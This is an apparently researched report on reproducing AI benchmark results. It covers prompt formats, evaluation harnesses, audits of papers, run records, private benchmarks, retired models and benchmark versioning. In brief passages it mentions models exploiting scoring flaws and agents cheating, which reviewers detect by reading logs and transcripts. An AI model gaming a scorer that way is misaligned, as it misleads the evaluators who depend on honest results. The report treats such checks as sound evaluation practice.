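With this method, the evaluator must still decide how to present the question. In the "cloze" style, the prompt contains only the question, and the harness compares the probabilities of the full answers. In the other common style, which comes from MMLU, the prompt lists the options and the harness compares the probabilities of their letters. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) reports results for both styles on the harder part of ARC, a set of school science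 questions. Mixtral-8x7B scored 56.7% with the cloze style and 81.3% with the MMLU style, while Falcon-7B fell from 40.2% to 25.9%. Mistral-7B led Llama-2-7B by 6.6 points with the cloze style and 29.6 with the MMLU style.

Model developers did not always say which prompt style they had used. Biderman and colleagues inferred that the published ARC scores for Mixtral-8x7B and Llama 2 probably came from the MMLU style, because the other prompts they tried did not reproduce them. Checking scores this way requires access to the model itself.

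The harness's developers do not favor particular benchmarks and want it to run any benchmark on any model, so each task has a recommended default configuration that users can change. Each task also has a version number, which the harness prints beside the score. If two scores on the same task have different version numbers, the task has changed and the scores may not be comparable. The number does not cover code that all tasks share, such as the part that calls the model, so anyone checking a score also needs the harness version.

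### What a shared harness removes and what it leaves

Without shared code, each team that adopts a benchmark writes its own version, and these versions differ in small ways. Biderman and colleagues describe a comparison of three implementations of MMLU: the original code, EleutherAI's and the HELM library's. The scores differed widely, and so did the ranking of the models.

Some of these differences come from decisions that look trivial. MMLU covers 57 subjects with different numbers of questions. The correct method is to average over all the questions, but some evaluators average the 57 subject scores instead, which can move the result by several points. If a model gets 60% on a subject with 100 questions and 80% on one with 900, its average over all the questions is 78%, but the average of the two subject scores is 70%. A programmer could also easily miss quirks in other benchmarks, such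 as ARC, where almost every question has four options but one has five.

A shared harness settles these matters once for everyone who uses the defaults, but it cannot give outsiders access to the model. Google never released PaLM, so the developers of the first Llama models had to copy PaLM's published scores into their comparisons. Many commercial services also withhold the token probabilities that EleutherAI's original method needs. Evaluators then have to use written answers, which brings back the variation from prompt formats and answer extraction. Running a large set of benchmarks through these services is also expensive, and Biderman and colleagues point out that the cost falls hardest on independent researchers, whose results would be the most credible.

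A harness also cannot make two providers serve a model equally well. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that bugs in the serving software or a badly configured chat template, which arranges messages into the format the model expects, can degrade a model in ways that are hard to see in its overall score. It advises evaluators to run a few questions first and compare the results with the developer's scores or other published ones. A large gap is a reason to investigate, but the developer may have used different settings, as the Claude 3.5 Sonnet case shows.

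The harness depends on other software packages, which change over time. If the code does not specify package versions, someone installing it a year later may get different behavior or an error. The Inspect Evals maintainers therefore keep a *lockfile*, which lists the exact version of every package, and contributors must update it whenever they change a dependency.

Everyone who uses a shared harness inherits its bugs. If a popular library averaged MMLU by subject, laboratories using it would get matching scores that were all wrong in the same way. With private code, different teams would at least be likely to make different mistakes.

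### Eight months of maintaining inspect_evals

The inspect_evals collection is a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, the Vector Institute and Arcadia Impact, which coordinates the project's volunteers. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes the collection's first eight months, by the end of which it held more than 70 evaluations. Most of the work was *porting*, or rewriting published benchmarks to run on Inspect.

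Volunteers work in groups of five to ten for five weeks, under a project manager. Each volunteer writes a plan covering what the evaluation measures, how it scores answers and how to verify the code. The project manager and another volunteer review the plan before any programming starts. Volunteers then work in pairs and test each other's code on part of the data.

Every contribution also goes through automated tests, including tests of any custom tools or scorers. Reviewers read logs to confirm that a frontier model or a human can complete the questions. Reading the logs catches broken tools, which would understate every model's ability, and may reveal models exploiting flaws in the scoring. If an agent fails every task in a small trial, the contributor must read the logs to rule out a simple fault.

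The maintainers now also ask for a *gold solver*, a small program that submits the correct answers. If it does not get full marks, the scorer or some other part of the code is broken. This test cannot detect a scorer that also accepts wrong answers.

As a last check on the port, contributors run a frontier model on part of the benchmark, and the result should be within 5% of the original's reference score. Larger deviations are fairly common because the original authors often omit details such as the temperature. The maintainers must repeat the manual tests whenever someone updates the code, which takes a lot of time.

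The 5% rule is a weaker check when the sample is small. Contributors should run the full dataset if they can, but to save money they often run a random 10% to 20% of it, or as much as $100 covers. On GPQA-Diamond, 20% is about 40 questions. If a model's true score is 80%, its score on 40 random questions will typically be off by about 6 percentage points. Even a perfect port would miss the published score by more than 5 points about 30% of the time, and a port with an error could easily pass.

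Contributors look for a mistake when their score is too far from the reference, but usually stop looking once it matches. Abbas and colleagues list buggy reference implementations among the field's main problems, so a match may just mean that the port has reproduced a bug in the original.

They also propose a way to decide how many times to run a benchmark. An evaluator runs 100 random questions ten times each, then calculates the average variance between runs of the same question and the variance between the questions' average scores. The evaluator has done enough runs when the first variance, divided by the number of runs, is much smaller than the second.

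In the earlier invented example of 198 questions, the two variances are about 0.023 and 0.135, so after four runs the first term is about 4% of the second. The rule suits estimates of performance on new questions but is less suitable for checking a rerun, where extra runs remain useful for longer.

The maintainers decided not to tune prompts to each model when comparing models. This keeps the conditions the same, but a standard prompt may suit some models better than others. METR instead chooses a scaffold for each model, which gives each one a better chance to perform as well as it can but means that anyone checking the results has more choices to reproduce.

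### An audit of 69 papers

Maintainers of a shared collection can repair code when it breaks, but researchers who release code with a paper often move on to other work. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* shows how hard such code can be to use a year later.

The researchers searched 425 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Software Engineering and found 78 that reported experiments with language models. They added seven from the 2024 Automated Software Engineering conference, where they considered only papers whose code or data had earned an ACM badge. Of these 85 papers, 69 used OpenAI models. Only 18 of the 69 initially seemed to provide complete, working code and data, and closer inspection confirmed this for only five.

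The team ran each of the five studies up to 30 times, or until it had spent $500. Sometimes it repeated only part of a study. It counted a published value as likely to be reproducible if the value fell within the middle 95% of the new results.

| What the study tested | Number of runs | Published values inside the 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Translating code between programming languages | 15 | 0 of 2 |
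| Summarizing code | 30 | None |
| Writing regular expressions (text search patterns) | 30 | 5 of 26 |
| Finding security flaws in C and C++ code | 30 | About two-thirds |
| Interpreting software logs | 30 | 25 of 32 |

None of the five reproduced fully, and the researchers judged that only the last two reproduced in part.

"Fully" is a demanding standard for a study with many results. Even if nothing had changed, each published value would have a 5% chance of falling outside its range. With 32 independent values, the chance that all of them would fall inside is about one in five. Most of the log study's misses were small. In one, the published value was 0.857 and the lowest new result was 0.862.

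Chance cannot explain the largest gaps. The translation study reported a success rate of 79.9% for programs written in Python, but the highest of the 15 new results was 56%. The original code did not specify the GPT-4 version, and the team had to build the software environment for the programming languages itself, so differences in either could have affected the result.

Several of these attempts may not have been true reruns because the model may have changed. The code for the summarizing and security studies did not specify a version of GPT-3.5 either, so the team used the January 2024 version. It used the same version for the regular-expression study, although that paper specified one from June 2023. The audit is therefore strong evidence that outsiders could not confirm most of the results, but much weaker evidence that the results were wrong when the authors published them.

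Most obstacles were ordinary software problems. Among the 18 papers that had looked promising, six had missing files, six had problems with package versions and five had other faults in the code. Five relied on models that OpenAI had withdrawn, which was the only common obstacle specific to commercial language models. Many papers also lacked the details needed to re-implement the work. Only 29 of the 85 reported the temperature, and eight did not identify the model.

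Outside review of the code did not prevent these problems. Of the 18 badged papers, 16 had received ACM's badge for reusable materials, which requires the materials to be complete and documented. A year later, half of the 16 did not meet those requirements. The researchers could not tell whether the original reviewers had missed problems or the materials had deteriorated since.

The sample was small and came from two conferences in one field. The studies tested how well models perform software engineering tasks, and few resembled a maintained benchmark such as METR's. The team also did not ask the original authors for help. This probably lowered the success rate, but it kept the test independent and matched the situation of someone who has only the published materials.

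### Official guidance on evaluation code

NIST's draft guidance from January 2026, AI 800-2, is voluntary and mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems. According to Princeton University's comment on the draft, the guidance includes practices for tracking results, debugging evaluations and sharing their details and data. It asks evaluators to consider publishing results for individual items as well as totals, and treats the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers want NIST to present transcripts as necessary for checking whether agents behaved safely.

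NIST accepted comments until March 31, 2026, but does not appear to have issued a final version by early December. The International Network's guidance, completed in July, still links to the initial draft. In November, NIST announced another draft, on measuring how much AI improves people's ability to do a task, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). (SI stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI.)

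The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that evaluators label versions of their code consistently, build it from separate parts that others can replace, and document what the evaluation measures and its known limitations. It also recommends that they start with small trial runs and preferably use an established framework such as Inspect or Moonshot, since custom code is more likely to contain errors.

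These three recommendations would make code much easier for an outsider to use, but they do not include publishing it. The guidance is for third-party evaluators running existing automated benchmarks. It leaves agent evaluations to other documents, although it notes that many of the same practices apply. It also leaves open what evaluators should prioritize if they cannot do everything.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published some of its own methods in a new Engineering Playbook, which it presented at the Network's July meeting in Seoul, according to its *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The playbook comes with open-source code, and AISI describes it as a snapshot that it will continue to update. Evaluators who use the code will therefore need to record which version they ran.

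### When to write the evaluation again

Open code is not enough for a rerun. In the audit, 13 of the 18 promising papers had released broken or incomplete materials. Even when the code works, rerunning it does not examine the original team's decisions.

A rerun is a better check than a re-implementation when the doubt is about chance, the settings or the model, because the code stays the same and can't explain a different result. A re-implementation is more informative when the doubt is about the code, or when the original team has made a claim broader than its own test. For example, a claim that one model has more scientific knowledge than another should hold with a different reasonable prompt and a different way of extracting answers. In the MMLU comparison, the ranking of models changed between implementations, which rerunning a single implementation would not have shown.

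Re-implementing an analysis used to be too laborious for most people checking a paper, but AI agents can now do much of the work. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) gave agents the original data from 48 social science papers and a structured description of each paper's methods. The agents wrote new analysis code without seeing the original code, the results or the papers. They largely recovered the published results, although performance varied considerably between models, scaffolds and papers.

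These were statistical analyses of existing data, so the agents did not have to rebuild an experiment. Re-implementing an AI evaluation also means writing prompts, calling a model and scoring its answers, and the new results would include chance variation. The study's design is still a useful guide, because people had already verified that the 48 papers were reproducible. When an agent got a different answer, the original result was unlikely to be the cause, so the researchers could look for it in the agent's work or in the description of the methods.

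People checking an AI evaluation can follow the same order, first rerunning the original code to confirm that they get the original score, then replacing one part at a time. On GPQA-Diamond, they might write a new answer extractor, then a new prompt, and finally move to another harness. If the score changes after one of these steps by more than chance would explain, they know which replacement to examine. The Inspect Evals maintainers ask contributors to let users override the dataset, solver, scorer and grader model, which makes these replacements much easier.

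Checkers who have read the original code may copy its assumptions, and those who know the target score may keep adjusting their version until it matches. Kohler and colleagues avoided both problems by withholding the original code and results from the agents. An evaluation team could do the same by having one person write the new version from the description and another compare the scores.

Someone checking a result with different software still needs suitable questions. Anyone can obtain the GPQA-Diamond questions, but many benchmark developers keep theirs private so that models cannot be trained on them. Abbas and colleagues found no standard way to access private test sets, so they had difficulty obtaining results on them even with open code.

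## Published run records, secret test items and retired models

If an evaluator publishes the run records behind a score, others can check much of the calculation without calling the model again. The harness already creates most of these records, but evaluators routinely discard them after calculating an overall score. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that releasing them should be the default. The records matter most when outsiders cannot rerun the evaluation because the evaluator keeps the questions secret or the provider has withdrawn the model.

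### What a run record must contain

Researchers need every value used in the calculation to re-analyze a result, and enough detail about the conditions to repeat a run. The table shows an example record for one run on munge_data, METR's data-conversion task. The human time is from METR, and the other values are invented.

| Field | Example | Check it blocks if missing | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
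| Human time | 56 minutes | Re-analysis | The curve needs a length for every task |
| Task family | Data conversion, four tasks | Re-analysis | A task's weight depends on the size of its family |
| Run number and status | Run 3 of 6, completed | Re-analysis | Crashed or missing runs can change the success rate |
| Score and pass mark | 0.91, pass mark 0.85 | Re-analysis | There is no result to recompute |
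| Transcript and output files | 41 steps, one Python script | Re-scoring | Nobody can see whether the agent succeeded or cheated |
| Model version and provider | Dated snapshot, developer's own interface | Rerun | One name can cover several versions of a model |
| Settings | Temperature 1, high reasoning effort, 32,000-token output limit | Rerun | Each setting can change the answers |
| Scaffold and budget | Version 2.1, up to 8 million tokens | Rerun | Better tools or a larger budget may raise the score |
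| Task and code versions | Two identifiers | Rerun | A later version may have different instructions or scoring |

Some gaps in a run record do limited damage. If the temperature is missing, a checker can still re-analyze the result or rerun the task with a guessed value, but won't know whether a different score comes from a wrong guess.

A missing status field is worse because it can make the original score ambiguous. Suppose an agent passes four of its six runs on munge_data and fails one, and the provider's server crashes during the last. The agent's success rate is 80% if the evaluator excludes the crashed run and 67% if it counts as a failure. Readers can't tell that the evaluator made this choice if the record lists only four passes and two failures.

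The record should also include the exact prompt, because each harness puts its own template around a question. OpenEval, an archive that accompanies the argument for releasing item-level data, stores the original question separately from the text the model received. It holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models.

### Every Eval Ever

Records are hard to compare if every team uses a different format. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, counted 31 formats among the results they collected. They created a shared format and a public database, which held more than 200,000 results by May 4, 2026.

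Each record is a structured text file that covers one evaluation run. It first lists who ran the evaluation, whether they also developed the model, and whether the result comes from an actual run or from a paper or leaderboard. It then identifies the model and how the evaluator accessed it, such as through a company's interface or with particular software on the evaluator's own machines. After that, it lists settings such as the temperature, followed by the results, the range of each metric and whether a higher score is better. An optional companion file contains the individual prompts, answers and scores, and for agents it can include every tool call.

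Converters produce these files from the logs of Inspect, EleutherAI's harness and HELM. Few fields are required, so the database can accept old results whose settings nobody recorded. Unknown settings are marked as missing rather than filled in with defaults. The automated check covers only the format, so a valid record may be far from complete and may lack the information needed to repeat the run.

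The database also keeps conflicting results, along with details that help explain the differences. For example, it includes MMLU scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 for LLaMA 65B, which differ because evaluators used different harnesses.

Recording exactly how a metric was computed can prevent results from appearing to disagree when they don't. *Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. It equals e^(L/N), where L is the model's total prediction error and N is the length of the text. Some programs measure the length in tokens and others in words. For Llama-2-7B on one text, the same total error gives a perplexity of 5.47 when N counts tokens and 8.79 when it counts words.

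Batzner and colleagues also reran three models on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared the results with HELM's published records, question by question. On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the scores matched, which is consistent with ordinary sampling variation. On a reasoning test, HELM's records for the open model Pythia contained empty answers that scored zero, while the reruns produced real answers that scored low. Someone who saw only the averages might have attributed both results to a weak model.

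For a third benchmark, Entity Matching, the records of the two runs contained different questions, even though both runs followed the same recipe. Batzner and colleagues traced this to a change in row order in the data-processing software. The item-level records revealed all three problems, but such records are not always enough to find the cause of a difference when details of how the model ran are missing.

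### How much evaluators disclose

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim et al., 2026) combines run data from Every Eval Ever with descriptions of benchmarks and models. Its website flags missing settings, thin documentation and conflicting scores, and shows whether a result came from the model's developer or someone else. It also traces each score to a specific measurement. For example, it traces GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH" to the model's accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, as reported by the company Artificial Analysis.

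Both projects have counted how much evaluators disclose.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 4 | Batzner and colleagues | Results that state the temperature, averaged over 31 formats | 23% |
| May 4 | Batzner and colleagues | Results that state the maximum output length, averaged the same way | 23% |
| May 4 | Batzner and colleagues | Results that state the platform that served the model, averaged the same way | 27% |
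| June | Reuel and colleagues | Results with every setting on a minimal list | 3.5% |
| June | Reuel and colleagues | Pairs of a model and a benchmark with reports from more than one party | 1.8% |
| November 11 | Evaluation Cards website | Results that disclose every setup item that applies | 22% |

The May averages weight each format equally, regardless of how many results it contains. If each result is weighted equally instead, the platform is missing from 98% of results, presumably because the largest sources omit it.

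For most benchmarks, the minimal list in the June count has only temperature and maximum output length. Maximum output length was missing from 95.6% of results and temperature from 93.9%. For agent benchmarks, the list also has the harness, an evaluation plan and the limits on the agent. No result in the database included the plan or the limits. The list leaves out random seeds and hardware, so even the 3.5% of results that meet it may be hard to rerun.

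The website's November figure of 22% appears to use a different measure from the June figure of 3.5%, and it covers 134,652 results, compared with 50,461 in June, so the two figures do not show that disclosure improved. The most common gaps were similar, with 77% of the November results lacking the output length and 76% lacking the decoding settings, such as temperature.

These counts cover only what was entered in the database, so they would miss a setting that an evaluator published in a paper's appendix but nobody copied into the record. Still, a reader who has to search for the temperature is not much better off than one who can't find it. On the 180 pairs that both developers and outsiders had reported, developers disclosed none of the basic settings, while outsiders disclosed 16.6% on average.

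Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which more than one organization had reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark. In 94 of them, the scores differed by more than 5%. The 5% threshold doesn't account for chance, which could easily produce such a gap on a 30-question test. The organizations may also have chosen different settings on purpose. So many settings go unreported that readers usually can't tell which explanation is right.

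### The case for open benchmarks and the case for secret ones

Publishing test questions makes an evaluation easier to check, but developers may then train on them, deliberately or by collecting web pages that contain them. Researchers call this *contamination*. A contaminated score can still be reproducible, because a model that has memorized an answer is likely to give it on every rerun.

*Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) cites a test in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from a programming-competition website and none of ten recent ones. The sample was small, and the recent problems may have been harder, but memorization is a likely reason for such a large gap. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites another study in which GPT-4 filled in hidden MMLU answers 57% of the time,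 well above chance.

Anyone can rerun an open benchmark, read its questions and find mistakes in its answer key. HELM, for example, publishes its prompts, outputs and scoring. With a secret benchmark, readers have to trust the owner, who alone controls the questions, the scoring and access to the test. Truong and colleagues point out that some owners also sell access or advice to the companies whose models they rank, which gives those owners a reason to favor paying clients.

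#### Does leakage matter more than reproducibility?

*Leakage* is a broader term than contamination and covers any way a model can gain information it should not have during development or testing. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) argues that leakage is the most serious problem in evaluating generative AI, and that evaluators should prevent it even if they have to give up reproducibility to do so.

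They count a test as leaked as soon as someone posts it online or sends it to a model over a network. By that standard, even METR's private tasks leaked when METR first ran them on a commercial model. The provider may have promised not to store the prompts, but the evaluator has to trust that promise, and everyone who handles the questions has to avoid mistakes.

Sculley and colleagues propose replacing fixed benchmarks with a procedure that evaluators can repeat using new tasks. In the Konwinski Prize, for example, contestants submitted AI systems that fix software problems. The organizers froze the systems for three months, then tested them on problems that programmers had reported in the meantime, so no contestant could have trained on them. Another organizer could repeat the procedure, but the same problems would no longer be new to later models.

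The proposal came from staff of Kaggle, a Google-owned company that hosts such competitions, so they had an interest in the conclusion. They also acknowledge evidence that heavy reuse did little harm to older benchmarks. Image-recognition models ranked in almost the same order on newly collected pictures as on ImageNet, a benchmark researchers had used for years. But developers trained those models on a fixed set of pictures that did not include the test. Language models train on much of the internet, which may include the test, so the ImageNet result is only weak evidence that leakage is harmless for them.

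Preventing leakage conflicts with allowing checks while a test is in use, but less so afterward. Once every model has taken the test, organizers can publish the questions and run records, and later leakage cannot change those scores. Competitions also work best when developers hand over their models to be run offline, which companies with closed models are often unwilling to do.

#### Mixed benchmarks

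Truong and colleagues recommend keeping a benchmark's content secret and publishing its design. The SAT, a US college entrance exam, works this way. The College Board keeps current questions confidential but publishes the test specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades.

They define content to include the questions, the answers and the method for combining question scores into a total. Hiding that method would be a mistake, because outsiders need it to re-analyze the results and a formula for weighting scores reveals nothing about the questions.

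Another approach is to publish only some of the questions. FACTS Grounding, which tests whether a model's answers stick to a supplied document, publishes half of its test set. If a model does much better on the public half, its developer may have trained on those questions.

This comparison needs many questions. If a model's true score is 80% on both halves and each half has 100 questions, the two measured scores will differ by up to about 11 percentage points 95% of the time through chance alone. With 1,000 questions in each half, that range shrinks to about 3.5 points. The halves also have to be equally difficult, which the owner can arrange by splitting the questions at random.

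Other benchmarks publish questions after using them. LiveBench regularly adds questions from sources such as recent news and keeps the newest ones private. Wohnig and colleagues propose a similar system, PeerBench, which would retire a fixed share of its secret questions each round and might release the retired ones for research. They propose using it alongside open benchmarks.

### NIST's blind tests

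In July, NIST (2026) launched a voluntary program of secret tests called the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). Data providers submit a dataset that nobody else can access, along with a task to perform on it. Model providers submit models, and NIST tests them all on the same data with the same metrics. NIST has used secret images to test face-recognition systems since at least 2006.

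AITE started with three tests and results from one model. NIST's *FAQs* list the subjects as quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics data and events in videos. NIST's announcement describes all three as image-analysis tasks for models that process both pictures and text. NIST plans four phases of growth and hopes to eventually offer hundreds of tests, but has not set dates.

A public leaderboard will show the dataset, task, model, metric, score and uncertainty for each result. The road map does not mention scores for individual items. Without these, outsiders could compare models but could not recompute the results, so they would have to rely on NIST's independence and competence. That is more reasonable than relying on a developer, because NIST is a public body with no model to sell.

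NIST warns that results on the current tasks may not hold on new data and are not an endorsement of any product. With only three tests, a high leaderboard position would be weak evidence of a model's general ability.

### What outsiders can check when the questions are secret

Evaluators can publish a score for every item without revealing the items, using codes in place of names. METR comes close to this with its published run data, even though most of its tasks are private. Item scores also let outsiders alert the test's owner to suspicious questions, such as ones that strong models tend to fail and weak models tend to pass.

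Outsiders would need the model's answers to check the scorer as well, but these often repeat parts of the question, and an agent's transcript may reveal an entire task. The test's owner may therefore have to keep the answers and transcripts private or remove the revealing parts.

Outsiders can use public sample tasks for a limited rerun, in which they test the harness and scorer, see example instructions, and compare their scores with the published ones for the same tasks. The samples are a good guide to the private tasks only if the owner chose them at random. Even then, 15% of METR's 228 tasks would be about 34, too few for a precise estimate. An evaluator can also report results for private tasks separately, as METR has done.

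Wohnig and colleagues suggest a way for the owner of a secret test to show that they did not change it after seeing the results. Before the test, the owner publishes *hashes* of the questions and answers, which are short codes calculated from the files. Changing one character would produce a different code. When the owner later releases some of the questions, anyone can calculate their codes and compare them with the published ones. A match proves that the released questions are the originals, but not that they were good or that nobody leaked them.

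A trusted third party can go further and rerun the full evaluation. The owner can share the secret items under a confidentiality agreement, but the third party usually still has to send the items to the model's provider. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes an alternative that Google DeepMind tested with several partners. The model and the questions go into a protected computing environment on Google's cloud, where the evaluator can't see the model's weights and Google can't see the questions. Cryptographic checks let each side verify that its material stays private.

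According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the auditing institute AVERI and then Singapore's AI safety institute used this method on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI used unpublished prompts from the industry group MLCommons, and the Singapore institute used its own. The nonprofit OpenMined wrote the software that coordinated the tests. A 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK institute used only public material, including the old model GPT-2.

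The pilot is good evidence that the method can work, but Flash-Lite is a small model from an earlier generation. Testing a much larger model, or an agent that needs tools and a virtual machine, could be harder. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, has agreed to do research with OpenMined, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*.

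If a third party runs the test and gets a similar score, readers know the result was reproduced, but they still can't judge the questions themselves. The third party's report is more useful if it includes how many questions its staff read and how many they thought were wrong or unclear.

### When a provider withdraws a model

Providers regularly retire old models because serving many models is expensive. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on language processing research. The study used an AI model to identify the models in 74,029 papers published since 2018. Of these papers, 20,575 used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

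By June 24, 2026, 71.6% of those 20,575 papers had used at least one model version that its provider had since deprecated, meaning that the provider had announced its retirement but may not yet have shut it down. 34.3% had used at least one model that had already been shut down. For 1,348 papers, or about 7%, this was true of every closed model they had used from the three companies. Researchers can therefore still rerun part of the work in most of the affected papers, although the missing model may be the most important one.

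Only 14% of the mentions of closed models gave the exact version. When a paper said just "GPT-4", Dong and colleagues used the retirement date for the whole family, so their figures are estimates. Without the exact version, someone checking a result may also not know which model to use, even if the provider still offers all of them.

Some biomedical papers are published after the models they mention have been retired. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) examined 8,931 mentions of models in biomedical papers. In 41.6% of them, the model had a retirement date within two years of the paper's publication. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was available for about 16 months, and a third of the 172 papers that mentioned it appeared after its retirement.

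The same source gives December 2026 as the retirement date for the original GPT-5. Once OpenAI withdraws the model, people outside the company won't be able to rerun METR's measurement of its time horizon, but they will still be able to re-analyze the published run data.

#### What archived outputs preserve

Researchers can use saved outputs to recompute a retired model's score and, if the outputs include full answers, to regrade them. Regrading can correct the scores if someone discovers years later that the original grader rejected correct answers in an unusual format. Saved outputs cannot show how the model would have responded to a different prompt or a new question.

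Published run records show how much a model's answers vary by chance only if the evaluator ran each question more than once, and no one can add runs once the model is retired. Evaluators who know the retirement date could do extra runs before then.

Dong and colleagues want researchers who use hosted models to report how they accessed the model, whether the provider has scheduled its retirement, and how much the experiments cost. They also want a plan for checking the results after the model is retired. Researchers could release the outputs, run the same experiment on a named open-weight model, or state that exact replication will become impossible.

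#### What an open-weight reference model preserves

Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it, whatever the developer does later. An evaluator can therefore run a benchmark on an open-weight model alongside the closed one and publish both scores. Suppose the open model scores 62%, and a checker reruns it after the closed model is retired. If it scores close to 62% again, the questions, code and scorer probably still work as they did originally. If it scores 50%, something has probably changed, perhaps a software package or the way the code extracts answers.

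Results from the open reference model can't confirm the closed model's 80%. The original team might have used the wrong settings for the closed model, or the provider might have cut some answers short, and neither fault would affect the open model. The closed model's saved outputs are better evidence of those problems. An evaluator who wants both checks has to keep the closed model's outputs and the open model's files.

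The files matter because companies that host open models also withdraw them. They withdrew four of Sarkar's eight model variants a month after the measurements. The evaluator should also record the exact variant and any reduction in numerical precision. Dong and colleagues found that 19% of the mentions of open-weight models did not give the model's size, so a reader might not know which file to download.

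## Versioned benchmarks and comparison tables

Evaluators revise benchmarks by repairing broken tasks, replacing easy ones, switching graders and moving to new software. Any of these revisions can change a score even when the model stays the same. A *version number* identifies the state of the benchmark that produced a score. People checking a result need it to find the right tasks and code, and readers need it to judge whether two scores are comparable.

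### What needs a version number

Benchmark tasks need a version number because a clearer instruction or an extra file can make them easier. Any reference data attached to the tasks needs one too. When METR revised 53 tasks for Time Horizon 1.1, it changed only the human completion time for 13 of them. An agent would see the same 13 tasks and should do equally well, but its time horizon could still change because METR plots success against human completion time.

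The scorer and any language model that grades answers also need version numbers. Artificial Analysis, which combines several benchmarks into an overall Intelligence Index, names the graders it uses. Three models share the grading on AA-Briefcase, its benchmark of office work, and the same model always grades a given pass/fail check so that results remain comparable. Replacing one of them would probably change some scores.

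The harness and the scaffold should have separate version numbers, because either can change without the other. The scaffolds METR uses include Claude Code and Codex, commercial products that their developers keep updating, so the product's name alone does not identify which version the agent used.

A change in the analysis code can alter a result even if nobody reruns a model. Version 1.1 of AA-Briefcase changed only the method that turns the graders' verdicts into ratings. The ratings changed, but the models' order stayed largely the same.

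The comparison table also needs a version number or a date, because it changes whenever someone adds a model or corrects a figure. METR's page of estimates has a dated log with 17 entries from March 2025 to May 2026. The date matters even when the benchmark keeps its name. METR kept the name Time Horizon 1.1 after the March 2026 correction, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

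### Major, minor and patch versions

Software developers often use three numbers for a version, as in 4.1.1. They raise the first, or *major*, number when a change will break other programs that rely on the software. They raise the second, or *minor*, number when they add something that won't, and the third, or *patch*, number when they fix a bug.

A benchmark's users mostly care about whether they can still compare scores, so a sensible adaptation would be:

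- **Patch:** a repair that should barely move any score.
- **Minor:** new or revised tasks that measure roughly the same thing. Readers can compare old and new scores only with the help of models that the evaluator measured on both versions.
- **Major:** a different quantity or scale, so that old and new scores are not comparable.

Evaluators don't all follow the same rule, so readers still need a changelog listing what changed in each version. Artificial Analysis publishes one for its index. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.1.1, which it called a patch, with new grader models and a newer edition of a banking test. Scores rose slightly, and the rankings stayed largely the same.

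In September, Artificial Analysis released version 4.2 of its index, which added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning about long documents. The new version also gave more weight to private tests and removed GPQA-Diamond because leading models were already scoring close to the maximum. By late November the index had reached version 5.0.1. The company's home page shows "Methodology updated" notices in the same feed as new results, where people looking up a score are likely to see them.

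The index shows why a column that mixes scores from different versions needs version labels. Top models scored 73 on the version before 4.0, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*. GPT-5.2 led version 4.0 with 51, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Claude Opus 5 led version 4.1.1 with 63. Artificial Analysis had substituted harder tests for three that the best models had largely mastered. Without version labels, a reader would think that AI had become much worse and then partly recovered.

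Scores can also change within a version. AA-Briefcase uses an Elo rating, which depends on how a model's work compares with other models' work. If Artificial Analysis recalculated every rating whenever it added a model, older models' index scores could change even though their work had not. So when it adds a model, it freezes the rating that counts toward that model's index score. It also fixes the scale by setting GPT-5.5, at medium effort, to 1,000 points.

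To convert a rating into an index score, the company subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000. A rating of 1,500 becomes 0.5, which contributes 7.5 points out of 100 because AA-Briefcase has a weight of 15%. Freezing ratings keeps published scores stable, but models added months apart were rated against different sets of models.

### Time Horizon 1.0 and 1.1

METR published its original time-horizon estimates, now called Time Horizon 1.0, in March 2025. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind them took people eight hours or less, so the suite was becoming too easy for the strongest models. METR released Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026.

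The update removed 15 of the original 170 tasks, revised 53 and added 73, for a total of 228. Only 102 tasks, less than half of the new suite, carried over unchanged. The added tasks all came from HCAST, METR's larger collection of software tasks, and had passed METR's quality checks since the original study.

The number of tasks rated at eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, while the number of those with a measured human time fell from six to five. The new suite has more tasks suited to strong models, but it relies more on estimates of how long those tasks take.

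METR moved from Vivaria to Inspect at the same time, so both the tasks and the harness changed. The table gives some of the old and new estimates in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. These estimates date from January 2026, before the March correction.

| Model | Time Horizon 1.0 | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314) | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) | −35% |
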